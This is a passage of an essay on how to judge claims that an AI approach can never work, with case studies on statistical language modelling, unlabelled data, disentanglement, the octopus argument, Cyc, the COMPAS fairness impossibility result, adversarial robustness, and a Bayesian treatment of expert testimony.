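Horning noted that computer scientists had mostly ignored the problem of learning grammars for ten years, and he suspected that Noam Chomsky's pessimism was part of the reason. Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the period, wrote in a 1969 essay on the philosopher W. V. Quine that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one". He argued that most sentences people say are new, so past frequency can't distinguish the probability that an English speaker will say a particular English sentence from the probability that they will say a particular Japanese one.

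Chomsky had made a similar point in 1957 with two strings of words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither had ever occurred in English, so he thought any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from the language, although only the first is grammatical.

This is correct if probability means a count of past occurrences. But a model can calculate the probability of a new sentence from patterns it shares with old ones. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text. In the model, each word depended on the previous one through a small number of automatically learned word classes. It gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had already argued, in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages*, that one could choose between grammars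 using ordinary statistical criteria.

Chomsky also objected that a good predictor need not explain anything. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who disagrees with Chomsky, summarises him as arguing that engineering success is irrelevant to science and that people do not choose their next word by looking it up in a table of probabilities. This is a claim about what linguists should want from a theory, so the success of language models does not refute it, and it gives engineers no reason to avoid probabilities.

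### A word tagger that got worse

An experiment at IBM, reported in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model* (Merialdo, 1994), gave a more practical reason for pessimism. It used a tagger, a program that marks each word in a text with its part of speech, such as whether "can" is a noun or a verb. The model had 76 tags. Each tag's probability depended only on the two tags before it, and each word's probability depended only on its own tag.

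Merialdo set the initial probabilities from counts in hand-tagged sentences. The program then adjusted them using about a million untagged words. In each round, it used its current probabilities to estimate how often each word occurred with each tag and how often each sequence of tags occurred, then recalculated the probabilities from these estimates. A dictionary limited the tags that each word could have.

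| Hand-tagged sentences | Correct tags at the start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 2,000 | 95.4% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| All 40,186 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The untagged text helped the weak taggers and harmed the good ones. Ten rounds of training on it increased the best tagger's errors by 60%. A tagger trained on a million untagged words and the dictionary, with no hand-tagged sentences, did worse than one trained on 100 hand-tagged sentences. Elworthy broadly confirmed these results in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?* (1994), and could predict whether the procedure would help from the quality of the initial model and how closely its training text resembled the new text.

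The procedure makes the model better at predicting words, as its designers intended, but the tags that best predict words are not necessarily the ones a grammarian would choose. Merialdo advised getting as much hand-tagged text as possible.

### What inputs reveal about labels

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) proved theorems that supported the pessimism. They assumed the learner had perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, as if from infinite unlabelled data, which is more than any real learner could have. They then asked how many labelled examples this knowledge would save.

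Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature, and an engineer wants to find that temperature. A labelled example is a temperature together with whether the part survived. A learner without unlabelled data can use the highest temperature that a part survived as its estimate. To be 95% sure of misjudging no more than 1% of future cases, it needs at most 300 labelled examples. A learner that also knows from unlabelled data how often each temperature occurs can choose the point between the highest survival and the lowest failure that splits the cases in that gap in half, and it needs at most about 185 labelled examples. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for strict accuracy targets no method can reduce the first figure by much more than half.

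If the temperature scale were printed on a strip of rubber, we could stretch the strip until the data were evenly spread, and any threshold on the original scale would still be a threshold on the stretched one. The distribution of temperatures therefore doesn't indicate where the part fails. It only helps the learner judge how much a mistake of a given size would matter.

One reply is that real data often fall into clusters whose members tend to have the same label, so a few labels are enough for thousands of examples. Ben-David and colleagues warn that relying on clusters can mislead. Suppose the measurements of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. Together they form a single hump, and the best border between the groups runs through its peak. A method that looks for a border where data are sparse will put it in the wrong place.

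Some theorists were more optimistic. Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, found large classes of problems in which unlabelled data help significantly. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, proved that the saving in labelled examples can become arbitrarily large if the set of possible rules is rich enough. But they said it was widely believed that the saving would be marginal without some compatibility between the inputs and the labels.

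### From labels to raw text

Around 2012 the practical evidence also favoured labels. Unsupervised learning had helped to revive deep networks in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group trained them layer by layer on unlabelled data before using any labels. But the network from his group that won the 2012 image-recognition contest learned from labelled photographs only. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out unsupervised training for simplicity, although they expected it to help. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton conceded that purely supervised learning had overshadowed it, and predicted that it would become far more important in the long run. So some leading researchers never accepted that labels were essential, but for several years they had few results to show for it. (The main exception was word vectors, lists of numbers computed from raw text that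 place words with similar uses close together.)

In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained a network to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, continued on unlabelled film reviews, and then trained it on 100 reviews labelled as positive or negative. It did about as well as a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. In June of that year, OpenAI's first GPT model, trained to predict the next word in several thousand books and then adjusted for each task, beat the best earlier systems on nine of twelve language tests. In October, Google's BERT, trained to fill in missing words, set records on eleven language tests. With GPT-3 in 2020, users could put a few examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model for each task.

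A hundredfold saving is consistent with a theorem that allows only a twofold one, because film reviews have the link between inputs and labels that temperatures lack. A reviewer's opinion affects the choice of words throughout a review, so a model that predicts the words well has to keep track of the opinion. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI, including Sutskever, had seen this in a network they trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units indicated whether the review was favourable, although nobody had given the network any ratings.

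Merialdo's result depended on a small model. It had only 76 tags to summarise the context, so it lost some grammatical accuracy whenever another use of the tags predicted the words better. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can represent grammar, topic and tone together. Merialdo also used the labels first and then trained on untagged text, which overwrote what the model had learned from them. Howard and Ruder instead used the labels last, to pick out what they needed from a model that had already learned a great deal.

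None of this is a general theory of when unlabelled data help. About seven months after BERT appeared, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) that this was still not fully understood.

### Why compression might help

In a 2023 lecture, *An Observation on Generalization*, Sutskever offered an explanation for why training a model for one goal, predicting text, makes it good at another, which had long puzzled him. His explanation starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same problem. If a model gives the next word a probability p, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

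Now let X be a large collection of unlabelled text and Y the data for some task, and let C be the size of a compressed file. A good compressor can store both together in less space than it needs for each separately:

C(X and Y together) < C(X) + C(Y)

The difference is the structure they share. Suppose Y includes a thousand labels for film reviews, half of them positive. Without any information about the reviews, the labels take 1,000 bits to encode, one bit each. If a model has learned enough from X to give the right label a probability of 95% each time, they take only 74 bits.

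Sutskever extends this argument to the best possible compressor, which would compress data to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. This compressor would use every regularity in X that could help with Y, so its user would have no reason to regret missing any. Nobody can build it, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. But Sutskever argues that a large network is a kind of program, that gradient descent searches for a good one, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal.

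This theory helps show what the earlier arguments left out. It is also consistent with Ben-David and colleagues, since the saving is close to zero if X and Y have little in common. It does not fully explain actual networks, because nobody knows how close gradient descent comes to the ideal compressor. Merialdo's tagger shows that the gap can matter, because every round improved its predictions of the text but most rounds made the tags worse. Sutskever also acknowledged that the theory does not explain why networks store what they learn in a form so easy to use for other tasks.

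### A rotation that no data can detect

One argument about missing information has held up. It concerns disentanglement, which means finding the separate factors behind an image, such as the position, size and colour of an object, and giving each its own number. Many researchers hoped that networks would learn to do this from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases in both the models and the data.

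Suppose a camera photographs a ball whose height and brightness vary independently. Call them z₁ and z₂, measured so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of any combination is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of many photographs would be a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

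u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the cloud looks exactly the same. The new factors are also independent and follow bell curves, but each mixes height and brightness. A network that describes photographs by u₁ and u₂ can reproduce them as well as one that uses z₁ and z₂. Both descriptions predict the same photographs with the same frequencies, so we could not tell which is right even from an infinite number of photographs.

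The problem also arises with other distributions. If height and brightness were spread evenly over a square, a rotation alone would turn the square into a diamond, which we could detect in the data. But a flexible network can first stretch each factor into a bell curve, then rotate, then undo the stretching. The new factors fill the original square, but each one mixes height and brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six leading methods on seven sets of images for which they knew the true factors. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. This fits the theorem, because the data alone did not determine whether a model found the right axes.

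A little extra information is enough to tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose the photographs come in pairs that differ in only one factor. If the ball rises by one unit, z₁ changes by 1 and z₂ stays the same. In the rotated description, u₁ changes by 0.71 and u₂ by −0.71. A learner that looks for a description in which only one number changes per pair will therefore reject the rotated one. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the learner needs to know only how many factors change, not which. Video can easily supply such pairs, because little changes from one frame to the next. In another study that year they found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to pick out good models.

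The success of language models does not conflict with the theorem, because most uses of a model do not require the true factors. A classifier that needs the ball's height can recover it from the rotated numbers as (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The theorem matters when someone wants to read each number on its own, as in some attempts to interpret a network's internals.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

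In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A invents a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience building one, the octopus can offer only vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks for help. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing useful to suggest.

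This argument includes testable predictions. Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a similar plea about a bear and the opening "Three plus five equals", and it did badly at both. They argued that no model trained purely on language could do the sum. That prediction was wrong almost as soon as they made it. In tests published by OpenAI in May 2020, GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition and about 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained worked examples. Language models now solve far harder problems and routinely give sensible advice about improvised tools and dangerous animals.

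In defence of the thought experiment, the octopus overheard only two people, while language models learn from millions of writers who describe bears, sticks and each other's mistakes from many angles. Such text contains a lot of indirect information about the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern that partly matches how people perceive the colours. The relations between colours are uneven, so text may reveal a swap between two of them, unlike the undetectable swaps that defeat disentanglement. Writers link red to blood, fire and ripe fruit, and few of those links would hold if red and green were swapped.

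The claim about understanding is harder to settle. If meaning requires a connection to things outside language, a system without one lacks meaning by definition, however well it answers. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2023 that a model's words may refer to things in the same way as most people's use of "Aristotle" does, through a chain of use that goes back to someone who had contact with the thing. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

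That dispute is still open in 2026, and better test scores will not end it, because the two sides disagree about what counts as understanding. The dispute also applies to fewer and fewer systems. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn meaning from form combined with some data about the world, and the leading models now train on text, images and the results of running the programs they write.

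## Recognise a limit that is real: claims that have held up

For decades, many researchers tried to give computers general knowledge about the world by writing it down as rules. Critics said this would never scale, and so far they have been right. Language models later learned such knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons. Two other no-go claims have also held up. One is that certain measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, and the other is that image classifiers remain vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly, so comparing them helps show what to look for in a new one.

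### Rules collected from experts

An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers have collected from specialists. One of the most successful was XCON, which worked out the parts for each VAX computer customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. DEC had earlier tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job.

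However, the rules took a lot of work to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

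Rules become harder to change as their number grows, partly because they affect one another. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 rules form 4,950 pairs and 6,200 rules form about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but whoever changes a rule has to find the ones that do.

Researchers who wrote rules for interpreting photographs had the same problem without XCON's success. Their programs were supposed to name the objects in a scene, using facts such as the usual height of a house. One program, SPAM, interpreted aerial images of airports and suburbs. It had just over 300 rules in 1985, according to VisionBib's bibliography *24.6 CMU MAPS Image Database System*, and more than 600 by the time of Harvey and Tambe's *Experiments in Knowledge Refinement for a Large Rule-Based System* (1993). A typical run applied rules between 50,000 and 400,000 times and took two to four hours,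 which made the rule behind a mistake extremely difficult to find.

Harvey and Tambe asked an expert to mark which pairs of objects satisfied SPAM's distance rules, such as the rule that hangars stand close to the paved areas where aircraft park. They then adjusted the distances to match the expert's answers. This helped less than they had expected, because the distance rules had little power and largely affected the same objects, so correcting one of them changed little.

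Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996), in *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, look back on a similar system for outdoor scenes, which their group had refined for eleven years. A program can recognise a house by its right angles, windows and small number of colours, but counting colours is useless for recognising a tree. Every kind of object therefore needed its own rules, and new rules could interfere with old ones. Draper and colleagues blame the failure of such systems on basic procedures for finding edges and shapes that were too primitive, and on the lack of a good theory of which procedure to run when. They believed progress in three-dimensional vision had largely solved the first problem, and that it was time to try again.

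That was a reasonable hope in 1996, but the revival never happened. The networks that became the standard method for image recognition after 2012 learned from labelled photographs what houses and trees look like, so people didn't have to write descriptions of them by hand.

### Dreyfus's critique

The best-known critic of hand-written knowledge was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in a 1965 report and then in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus argued that common sense does not consist of facts and rules. The rule that one leaves a tip in a restaurant, for example, has exceptions for self-service and for countries where nobody tips, and those exceptions have exceptions too. If each rule needs a further rule for when it applies, the list never ends. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress through skills and a feeling for the situation, which come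 from having a body and growing up in a culture.

Dreyfus used a related argument about chess. Strong players notice the promising part of the board at once, whereas a program has to count out moves, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. In 1965 he reported that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. He later insisted that he had only described the programs of the time. But he had also thought that counting out moves could not replace insight, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second.

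Dreyfus was wrong about chess because its rules fit on a page and never change during a game, so the programs mostly lacked speed, and computers became vastly faster. He was right about common sense because writing it down as rules takes hours of expert work, which do not get cheaper in the same way. His own explanation, that common sense requires a body, was at most partly right, because language models now show a good deal of common sense without one.

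### The reply that the programs were too small

Defenders replied that nobody had yet written enough rules. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, agreed that expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed on anything their builders had not foreseen, and that adding knowledge took too much labour. But they thought one very large collection of everyday knowledge would solve both problems. A program that failed on a specialist question could use general knowledge instead, and a program that already contained a lot of knowledge could learn new things by comparing them with old ones. Douglas Lenat had left Stanford in 1984 to build this collection, called Cyc.

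In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) forecast that people would enter knowledge by hand at a fairly constant rate. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and after that it would make its own discoveries. They estimated that fewer than a million frames, or structured descriptions of concepts, would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They were impatient with people who wished for a shortcut, such as "If only our neural net were big enough."

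Cyc is useful evidence because its builders carried out the test. *CYC: a large-scale investment in knowledge infrastructure* (1995) reports about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc", but said it still lacked specialist knowledge. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that the promised breakthrough never came.

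| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | about 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Time | about 10 years | about 40 years |
| Learning that speeds up as knowledge grows | expected | did not happen |

These figures also allow a rough check on the most important part of the forecast. The first million axioms took 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The remaining 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. The two counts may not use quite the same definitions, but the rate rose by only about half, far short of the take-off the plan depended on.

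Hiring more people did not help either. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, say that larger teams generally produced less in total because their work became less coherent. Reasoning was another obstacle. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that a program with enough knowledge would need no sophisticated new way of reasoning. By 2023, however, Cyc had more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, and its engineers sometimes had to write another for a new application. Its general-purpose reasoner, a last resort, failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off.

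*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's ideas may have failed to spread because the system was closed. That may explain why few outsiders used it, but Cyc's own staff had full access, and it still did not learn to teach itself.

The defenders were right that a program needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong about where it could come from, as language models later showed. The claim that has held up is that people cannot give a computer general common sense by writing the rules themselves. It does not apply to narrow tasks such as XCON's, or rule out a language model that writes the rules or works with a system like Cyc, as Lenat and Marcus proposed.

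### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both cannot also have the same error rates for both.

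The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- **p**, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend
- **FNR**, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk
- **FPR**, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk

In a group of N people, N·p reoffend, and the tool correctly rates N·p·(1 − FNR) of them high risk. Another N·(1 − p) do not reoffend, and it wrongly rates N·(1 − p)·FPR of them high risk. By the definition of PPV, the wrong high-risk ratings and the right ones are in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV. Therefore

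N·(1 − p)·FPR = N·p·(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by N·(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different p, their FPRs must also differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 140 |
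| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B.

More data may improve the tool but can't remove the conflict. If PPV rises to 0.9 and FNR falls to 0.1, the false positive rates drop to 0.10 and 0.025, which is still a ratio of four to one. The ratio depends only on p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The equation also applies to a human judge, because it involves only counts of people. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk, but nobody can predict crime that well.

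In Chouldechova's data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It was actually nearly twice as high, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The equation therefore implies that at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups, but it does not determine which.

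Since nobody can meet all three goals, people who build or study such tools have had to choose among them. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalising the error rates, or only the one that matters most, which generally means giving up equal PPV. Other researchers prefer to apply the same risk threshold to everyone and accept unequal error rates.

Chouldechova shows how the choice depends on the use of the rating. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 10 months to a sentence. Non-reoffenders then serve an extra 3 months on average in group A but only 0.75 months in group B, so the false positive rates matter a great deal. If a high-risk rating instead brings treatment or support, the people the tool misses lose out, and unequal false negative rates may be the greater concern. Which error rate matters more is a question of fairness, and a larger data set would not settle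 it.

### Small changes to images

The claim about image classifiers has no such proof. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. These changes are called adversarial because someone chooses them to cause a mistake. Many researchers have tried to make networks resist them, but later attacks defeated most of the defences they published.

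In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they tested nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more, whose inventors knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test against them. All thirteen were much weaker than reported.

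One approach that has lasted is adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images along with their correct labels. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects, and changes each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 46% in 2017, meaning that their network classified that share of the pictures correctly under the strongest changes they tried. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, under a tougher test. Ordinary networks classify more than 99% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

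Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap is fundamental. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks rely on faint patterns that help predict the label but go unnoticed by people. A small change can reverse such a pattern without altering what a person sees. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had already constructed a task in which a classifier provably cannot be both highly accurate and robust, because high accuracy requires using patterns like these.

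Other results suggest that networks are too small or have too little data. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple task with d input numbers in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with √d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a network needs about d times as many weights to fit its examples smoothly as it needs only to fit them. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the distance between CIFAR-10 pictures of different objects is several times the size of the permitted changes. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these pictures must therefore exist, though training may not find it.

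Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of data. Their curves level off at about 90%, and they judged that getting far beyond 74% by scaling alone would be impractical. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. Perfect robustness on this test is thus an unreasonable goal, though a better method might still do as well as people. The claim that classifiers stay vulnerable has therefore held up in practice, but its supporters have not shown that it must hold.

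### Four signs of a real limit

These cases suggest four signs that a limit is real, and the mistaken claim that neural networks were a dead end is a good test of them.

| Sign | Hand-written common sense | Equal fairness measures | Robust image classifiers | Neural networks in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit follows from an identity or a known mechanism | Partly: scarce labour and interacting rules | Yes, an identity | Partly: reliance on faint patterns | Only with one trained layer |
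| It covers the obvious variants | Mostly | Yes, including human judges | Many defences, but adversarial training helps | No |
| Varied attempts by people with reason to succeed have failed | Yes | Not needed, given the proof | Mostly | Apparently |
| Added resources bring little | Yes | Yes, the ratio stays the same | They help, but slowly | Nobody had tried |

The first two signs are the most informative, because someone who knows why an approach fails can work out which changes might rescue it. The bound on learning parity by gradient descent and Locatello's theorem about unlabelled images also explain why an approach fails. Failed attempts and wasted resources are weaker evidence, since people may all have overlooked the same thing. There are only a few cases, all judged in hindsight, so the signs are a guide with an unknown error rate.

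In 1970 neural networks did show some signs of a real limit. Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover the obvious variant, a machine with several trained layers, though a reader could easily think they explained why the whole approach had to fail.

The American groups' failed attempts to train several layers were more impressive evidence, but less varied than they seemed, because most used units that switch abruptly between on and off. With such units, a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so there is no way to tell from it which way to adjust the weight. Back-propagation works with units that respond smoothly. Nobody had shown that training several layers was impossible, only that it was hard with the units these groups had chosen.

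Hardly anyone had tested the effect of more resources, and the machines of the time were tiny. *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 1988), a column that the roboticist Rodney Brooks republished with a commentary in 2025, mentions a prediction from the early years of Widrow's group. According to the commentary, the group's machine had 102 adjustable weights in 1962. A quarter of them were not adjusting, mostly because of bad soldering, but the machine had learned to work around the faults. Widrow planned to have 1,500 weights within a year. Brooks notes that machines that converse in English eventually needed more than a billion times as many.

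Brooks also judged both expert systems and neural networks in the 1988 column. He wrote that expert systems were brittle because they described the world too simply, and that making the descriptions broader had been "frustratingly difficult". He had identified a mechanism and reported that the obvious remedy was not working, and his judgement has held up. He could say only that neural networks had disappointed people once before and that little had changed since, apart from a few technical improvements and much faster computers.

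## Decide how much the claimant's word should count

Most people who have to act on a no-go claim cannot check the argument behind it. A funder may know only that a respected researcher says an approach will never work. Experts dismissed many-layered networks and learning from raw text, and both succeeded, which is some reason to doubt such statements. But nobody has the data to support a general rule like the one the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1962, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

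### Why famous failures give no failure rate

People remember mistaken no-go claims because the successes that refuted them are famous, but they tend to forget correct ones, which usually lead to nothing memorable. For example, in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and few people remember the designs it ignored.

No-go claims can look much less reliable than they are if later writers mention the wrong ones more often than the correct ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts made 1,000 no-go claims and 50 were wrong. If later writers mention 40 of the wrong claims but only 10 of the 950 correct ones, 80% of the claims a reader comes across will be wrong, although the true failure rate is 5%.

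A claim can also look correct because people acted on it. Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, quotes a textbook account of one such case. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. With few people still working on the problem, slow progress afterwards was weak evidence that the committee had been right.

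A fair sample would have to start from the claims instead of the outcomes. For example, somebody could list every claim in the papers from one 1990 conference that some method cannot reach some goal, record the reasons given, and then find out whether anyone had seriously tried the method and what happened. They would count the untested claims separately. No such collection seems to exist for machine learning.

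The collections that do exist are much less systematic. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence. Forty-six came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He warns that the sample may be heavily biased, partly because most of the forecasts were easy for the compilers to find. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and he thinks sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write one.

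A 1972 survey he cites comes closer to a fair sample, because 67 computer scientists answered the same question before anyone knew who was right. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The first group was clearly wrong. But the question was about timing, so even this survey doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

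Lists of mistaken pessimism are worse. One that circulated on a web forum has four entries about AI, and two of them are doubtful. One is Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of library indexing, who wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". In context, Taube meant that a machine cannot have the experience of playing, such as seeing at a glance that a line of squares is empty. He did not deny that it could choose good moves. The other is Hubert Dreyfus, who later insisted that he had only described the chess programs of his time.

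### Promises that failed

Failed promises are just as easy to collect, often on the same subjects.

| Subject | Promise that failed | Denial that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world champion within ten years (it took forty) | Dreyfus, 1965: counting out moves cannot replace insight |
| Recognising patterns | US Navy, 1958: the perceptron will lead to a machine that walks, talks and is conscious | Satosi Watanabe, 1974: a computer cannot do it without human help |
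| Everyday knowledge | Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: a large hand-written collection will start to learn by itself | Bender and Koller, 2020: a model trained only on text cannot add three and five |

The promises also get exaggerated when people repeat them. Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but it is unclear whether he meant it that way. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many other errors.

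### How far "impossible" should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a reader would need to know about an expert. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. When an expert says that an approach is impossible,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the expert saying so if it is impossible) / (chance of the expert saying so if it is possible).

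The rates in this table are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. In each row, the reader starts out 50% sure that the approach is impossible.

| Type of expert | Says "impossible" when it is | Says "impossible" when it isn't | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful specialist | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Critic who dismisses nearly every rival method | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Researcher who hardly ever rules anything out | 30% | 1% | 97% |

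The critic in the second row rejects more of the hopeless approaches than anyone else, but the critic's word is almost worthless because the critic rejects workable approaches almost as often. For the same reason, a list of famous failures is little help. Estimating the rate in the third column requires counting the workable approaches that experts did not reject, and the list leaves those out.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who at first gives a 20% chance that the approach is impossible has odds of 1 to 4. The careful specialist's claim raises these odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, so this reader should still think the approach can probably work.

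If three careful specialists reach the same conclusion independently, the odds triple three times, from even to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If they are all repeating one argument from the same source, the odds should triple only about once, to 3 to 1, or 75%. In 1970 a funder could have heard that neural networks were a dead end from a dozen people who had all got the idea from *Perceptrons*.

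### What Yudkowsky said about neural networks

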